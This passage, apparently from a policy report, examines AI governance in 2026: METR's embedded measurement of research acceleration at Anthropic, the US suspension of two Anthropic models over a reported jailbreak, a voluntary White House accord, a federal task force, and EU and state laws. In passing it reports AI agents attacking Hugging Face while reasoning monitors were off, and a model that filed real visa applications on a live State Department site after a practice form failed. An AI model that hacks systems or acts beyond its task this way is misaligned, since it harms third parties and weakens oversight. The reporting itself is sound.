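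Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but even they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by a waiver. A statute written in public would partly meet his objection, but it would not satisfy the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off.

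## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

A limit on the speed of AI development is of little use unless someone can measure that speed. Companies know their own pace best, but they have reasons to misreport it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the independent group whose estimate of the company's pace was cited earlier, measure it from inside the company. METR published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

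### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October, a team worked with Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything was likely to stop the trend. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. AI companies do give it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

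thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it saw:

- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- figures on the computing power used in training and on the efficiency of training methods over the years
- records of headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees

The two Anthropic researchers who, in METR's view, knew most about the subject met the team often and did some of the analysis themselves.

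Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It could therefore compare internal records with each other, which makes a false figure harder to sustain, but it could not rerun the tests.

### Nearly two years of progress in one

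METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests of varying difficulty into one score, so it can still measure improvement after models get everything right on the easier tests.

The important measure here is how fast the score rises. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the invented example of a score that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, which means the pace has doubled. METR found that the actual score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

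That result depends partly on unreleased models. METR could place such a model on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent ones, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models.

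The table converts METR's estimates into months of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress in 12 months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
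| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | 24 months (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. It also depends on an assumption about how tasks are spread along a scale of difficulty. If the tasks that only the newest models can do are assumed to be far harder than the rest, rather than slightly harder, the same results count as a bigger step. Most of the alternative assumptions that METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the test scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic has barely sped up.

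METR's overall judgment therefore relies on its other evidence, and the team was not unanimous about it. The judgment also covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration and other factors cause the remaining 20 percent. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as it used to, then without AI's help it would still be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

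This guess rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

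One Anthropic researcher, cited by Brinsa, recalled that some experiments never happened because programming a single idea could take up to two days. With AI's help, people now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Anthropic's own figures also show AI doing more of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the company's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of it from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The February figure is too low for autonomous work to explain an acceleration that began the previous October. If AI caused the acceleration,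 it did so mostly as an assistant, as Anthropic's staff also told METR.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even if the figure is right, the company as a whole could be gaining much less. If an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run, programming 12 times faster cuts the total to about 5.4 days, so research moves only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the pace, unless AI also shortened the runs or helped people choose better experiments.

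The 80 percent figure is still the weakest number in the study. Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without Claude. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the scores began to climb faster, and that weakens the argument from timing.

### Anthropic's early-warning line

METR also checked Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company published a risk report that placed its models below that threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic considered AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

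The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report's "less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

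METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes acute, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on what should count. If total progress counts, a pace of about 2 puts the company roughly at the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's guesses put it somewhat below, at about 1.7 (a pace of 2 divided by the 1.2 that would remain without AI). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold has been crossed, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said the same in its latest filing for investors, citing its current pace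 and what it expects from its next models. The company has so far said only that it is evaluating the implications.

METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the evidence in its earlier review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. Six months later, METR thought it had found such a speedup.

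### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, but not what the material was.

Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. Nor can they check METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which matters even more for predicting a singularity, because the public has only the conclusion and METR's doubts about it. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

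In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but he considers the details commercially sensitive and thinks that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this defence some support, since teams in the model often take more risks once they know how close their rivals are. But the same argument counts against publishing the main result. A competitor that learns Anthropic has doubled its pace, with no obstacle in sight for a year, has a strong reason to hurry even if it doesn't learn how Anthropic did it. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a government. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion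 that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report.

Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence. An accountant can check a company's books against settled standards, but the science of losing control of AI has none, and companies don't make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She was writing in a personal capacity, but METR accepts much the same criticism of its own study, saying that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

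### Has the feedback loop begun?

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the test scores but interprets them differently, Rodriguez reports. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for that jump.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the index used to rise 15 points a year but rose 28.5 in the past year, 1.9 times as much. If 7.5 of those points were a jump from one unusually large training run, the underlying rise was 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. The index would then rise 21 points the next year, not 28.5, unless Anthropic made another such jump.

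The models that came after Mythos are the best public evidence against Ord's reading. If Mythos had been a single leap, scores should then have returned to a slower climb, so the later models made a lasting change look more plausible. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also says that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but a sceptic can't test an argument that rests on redacted evidence. Outsiders can still check METR's result against public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on the result, and came away convinced.

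Other doubts concern the comparison with Anthropic's past. METR acknowledges that the company may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was only catching up, the pace of the whole field has changed less than Anthropic's own.

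Even if AI is reliable only on internal tasks that take minutes, as Ramez Naam's findings suggest, it could still double the speed of research, because an assistant doesn't have to be reliable if its mistakes are easy to spot quickly. One Anthropic researcher described people giving Claude ten ideas at a time to see which ones worked. If eight fail quickly, they still have two results that might otherwise have taken days of programming. Naam's findings are stronger evidence against full self-improvement, because nobody would be there to throw out the failures.

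Tests with clear answers may exaggerate AI's progress on messier work, but they can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores are not improving much faster than before, even though AI is now helping to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

The study changed some experts' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. thezvi was less surprised, because Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

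The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is one of the reasons. It does not yet show an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in speed would have to bring the next one sooner. If the pace doubles once and then stays there, every two years of progress at the old pace takes one year. METR thinks the pace may still be rising and can't rule out a much faster one within six months, but a single change in slope doesn't establish either.

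### Evaluators who stay

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September are a lasting arrangement, separate from METR's acceleration study, which ended in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms. The table compares these terms with those of the acceleration study and the pilot review at OpenAI. The source for the pilot review is CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

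| | Acceleration study at Anthropic | Embedded team at Anthropic | Pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Since October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Who | A METR team | Six METR employees | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research |
| Access | Data that Anthropic supplied; interviews | Company laptops, office space, and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
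| What the company may remove | Anything not already public | Customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture | Sensitive information |
| May evaluators reveal that something is missing? | Yes, and whether their conclusions depend on it | Yes, and whether they think the removal was justified | No |

The embedded team has much more freedom to publish than METR and Redwood had when they wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary. Anthropic can't block METR's assessments, and it encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. It is less clear whether the new terms would have protected the evidence that Anthropic removed in November, because figures on how efficiently the company trains its models might count as details of architecture.

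METR is the only group at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

An embedded team could check some limits on speed much better than others. For the 14-day wait, evaluators with access to internal records might see when a model finished training and which research jobs used it over the next two weeks. That would partly answer Tech Trenches' complaint that outsiders can't verify the wait. A cap on the rate of progress would be far harder to enforce. If a law limited companies to 1.5 times their historical pace, the test scores could not show whether Anthropic was complying, because they are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace.

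Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the access but thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and thinks Anthropic should admit more as its models become more capable.

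Anthropic's own figures support his view. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, or 5,000 for each of the METR team's six members. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. The team could not investigate every blocked decision. It could look at the 50 or so urgent cases that Anthropic's monitors pass to human reviewers each week, but it would then depend on the monitors to select the right ones.

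Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only advise and publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement unless a law made evaluators compulsory. But bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings and warn investors, legislators and rival companies, any of whom might put pressure on Anthropic.

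Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR refuses payment, which helps its independence, but it still needs access to do its work, so a company can punish an unwelcome report by offering less access next time. Anthropic's evaluators also include Accenture, a large consulting firm, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face.

So far, Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting outsiders. OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators and run its pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. METR has now worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which puts it in a good position to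 compare them but also gives each company a reason to limit what METR sees.

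## The White House: a suspended model and a voluntary accord

Unlike METR, the American government can have a model switched off. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let companies choose whether to show the government their models. In September he asked the leading companies to police themselves.

### A review that companies can decline

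Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns cybersecurity. It gave three bodies 60 days to design a way of reviewing models before release: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The review has four steps:

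1. The agencies run classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

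Developers can decline to take part, and the order states no penalty for declining. It also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit. Officials may share their test results with developers, but the order gives them no power to demand changes or delay a release.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said the industry and the investor David Sacks had objected. Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version. Newsday reports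 that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had dismantled in its first year.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it builds substantial machinery for the government. A later president or Congress could make the same tests compulsory without inventing them.

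Even a compulsory version would do little about self-improvement. The tests measure hacking ability, so they would not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at breaking into computers. The order also does not stop a company from using a model to build its successor during the 30 days before release to outside partners.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

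According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June that cited national security authorities and imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched off both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running.

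American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if nothing leaves the country, so export controls can apply to a product sold at home. Anthropic said that to be sure of complying, it had to cut off Americans too. A company able to check its users' nationality might have kept its American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to do this.

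The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

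The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything.

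That is a strong argument if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, but Anthropic had a reason to make it sound trivial. The government could have corrected the account by publishing its evidence. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that when the controls ended, officials had still not told the company why they imposed them.

The government backed down in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5,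 clearing the model’s return*.

The episode shows that the executive branch can move as fast as a company. Officials acted within days of Fable's release, compared with six months in the first section's example. They could act this quickly because they used existing powers and did not have to publish evidence or hear the company's reply first. Skipping those steps also makes it hard to tell whether they were right.

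It is less clear that this power could interrupt an intelligence explosion. According to Anthropic, the directive barred its foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the two models. Much of the company's research staff could therefore have kept using Mythos 5 to develop its successor while customers had no access. To prevent that, an order would have to cover internal use by all employees.

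### Caution or retaliation?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute escalated in February 2026. As MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label officials usually apply to foreign threats. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

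This history makes it reasonable to suspect the June directive was further punishment. The government named only Anthropic's models, although the company said a rival's model could do the same things.

But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited that model to a small group of vetted partners. Officials' worries about hacking therefore extended beyond Anthropic, the company they were fighting, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. The Commerce Department also approved Fable fairly quickly, and Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. Either explanation could be true on this evidence.

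Keeping the reason secret is harmful in both cases. If companies believe that officials use safety powers against firms they dislike, they have more reason to please officials and less to improve their safeguards. They will also be slower to trust the government in a real emergency. Brad Carson, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a dangerous model in extraordinary situations. He thought the process should be clear and treat every company alike, and that the Anthropic decision did not meet that standard.

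Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The June order provides for the government to help pick them, but only if the developer agrees.

### The administration's case for speed

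The administration was willing to stop a particular model but opposed a general slowdown. Its reasoning, as the June order and its officials present it, has four parts:

- America leads the world in AI because its industry is talented and inventive, and because the government refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".
- AI makes the country stronger, so falling behind would be dangerous in itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".
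- Excessive regulation could weaken American companies against their Chinese competitors.
- The best models are also needed for defence. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools that can protect their systems.

The last point is the most persuasive. If criminals will soon have a model that finds flaws in hospital software, hospitals are better off finding those flaws first. This is a reason to give defenders early access, which is the purpose of the order's 30-day review and list of trusted partners. The argument doesn't support training the next model faster, since that model may create new dangers before hospitals have dealt with the old ones.

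The race model of Armstrong and colleagues offers some support for staying ahead, since a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions and still win. But a lead improves safety in that model only because the leader uses it to take those precautions, so a country that refuses on principle to slow down gives up that benefit.

The administration's case also focuses on what foreign rivals and criminals might do with AI. But America was already ahead when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while an American company was testing them, so being ahead doesn't stop a company from losing control of its own systems.

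### The accord of 29 September

The administration responded to that problem with a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

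The accord describes four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* goes through them in detail.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways | What counts as alignment, and how much risk is too much |
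| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes any problems | How independent the team must be of the people it checks |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Who the auditor is and which tests it uses |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that problems are fixed | What happens if the committee does nothing |

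The first layer's one advantage over the June order is that it covers training as well as deployment. If OpenAI had properly carried out the accord before July, the checking team might have noticed that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests.

The accord is voluntary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the companies face no penalties and don't have to publish their audits. It contrasts this with the European Central Bank, which gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The AI companies, whose models might make such attacks possible, had no deadline or supervisor to satisfy.

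A former government negotiator makes a similar criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He worked for the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. He says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He finds "will" only in a promise to hold regular meetings about standards.

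The text may be slightly firmer than he suggests. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed their companies to the measures whether or not the government later writes them into law. American regulators can also act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, so a signatory that falsely claimed in public to have an outside auditor would run some risk. But a company that hired an undemanding auditor could make the same claim truthfully. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

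Trump said the accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect", called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord also left out the request that Amodei had made 17 days earlier. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that the accord does not address pacing, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The four layers might catch a model that misbehaves, but a company could satisfy all of them and still double the speed at which its models improve.

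The accord's effect inside the companies is hard to judge because some had begun similar measures before signing. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators by mid-September, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. METR's embedded evaluators started work at Anthropic about two weeks after the signing, but under Anthropic's earlier promise.

### The Super Intelligence Force

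Trump followed up the accord on 4 October by announcing a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton in charge. Its other leaders are Ferguson, the FTC chairman who compared an antitrust exemption to digging a moat; Emil Michael, who heads research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

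The Force's main task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its citizens. It must also write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. The Force has 120 days, during which AI capability will double once if it doubles every four months. The report should therefore arrive in February 2027.

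Accident reporting became the Force's first practical concern. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The model had submitted them in May and August, months before the public heard about them.

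The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the Force asked Michael to design a process for reporting incidents to the government. The next day, the NSA, CISA and the federal standards institute published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

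Michael described progress on national reporting standards at another meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, so companies that report attacks may soon have less legal protection.

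Prompt reporting would fix a weakness seen in July, when for days Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened. An office that received reports from both could have connected them sooner. But reports describe accidents that have already happened, and a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI missed its own early warnings.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the new task force will coordinate investigations and recommend priorities for prosecutors. It focuses on people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. That approach is hard to apply to a model that breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, because prosecutors usually have to show what a person knew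 or intended.

The Force's leaders know more about law and business than about AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that Clayton is not an AI researcher or technology executive. He spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Ferguson is a lawyer, Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

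Clayton's experience is useful for some of this work, since his former agency makes companies disclose bad news to investors. Michael and Kupor have worked with technology companies for years, and the Force can call on specialists at the NSA and elsewhere. The Force would need those specialists most if a company claimed that its AI research was speeding up safely. In August, a METR team began a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and its members still did not all agree on the result. Officials without comparable skills or access would have to take the company's word or stop the work on a suspicion they could not test.

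## Laws already passed in Europe and the American states

Unlike voluntary accords, the laws passed by the European Union, California, New York and Illinois bind developers of the most capable AI models. The state laws mostly require companies to describe their risks and report accidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also order a company to take a model off the European market. None of the four laws limits how fast a company may improve its models, and all are weakest when a company does not release a model.

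### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if the models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

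The American compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that Illinois' SB 315 requires audits for developers above the same revenue threshold.

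Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) and the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 summarise California's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* covers New York's, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) covers Illinois's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
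|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A summary of the content used in training | A safety framework; a report before offering a new model to third parties | Safety protocols | A safety framework; a report before deploying a new model |
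| What they must tell officials | Technical details on request; serious incidents | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
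| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can an authority stop a model? | Yes, on the EU market | No express power | No express power | No express power |

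Before seeking a model's withdrawal, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model with outside experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can call for safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. Companies may comment on preliminary findings before the Commission fines them. This rule took effect on 10 August and appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic had no such protection when Washington forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but Washington acted within days.

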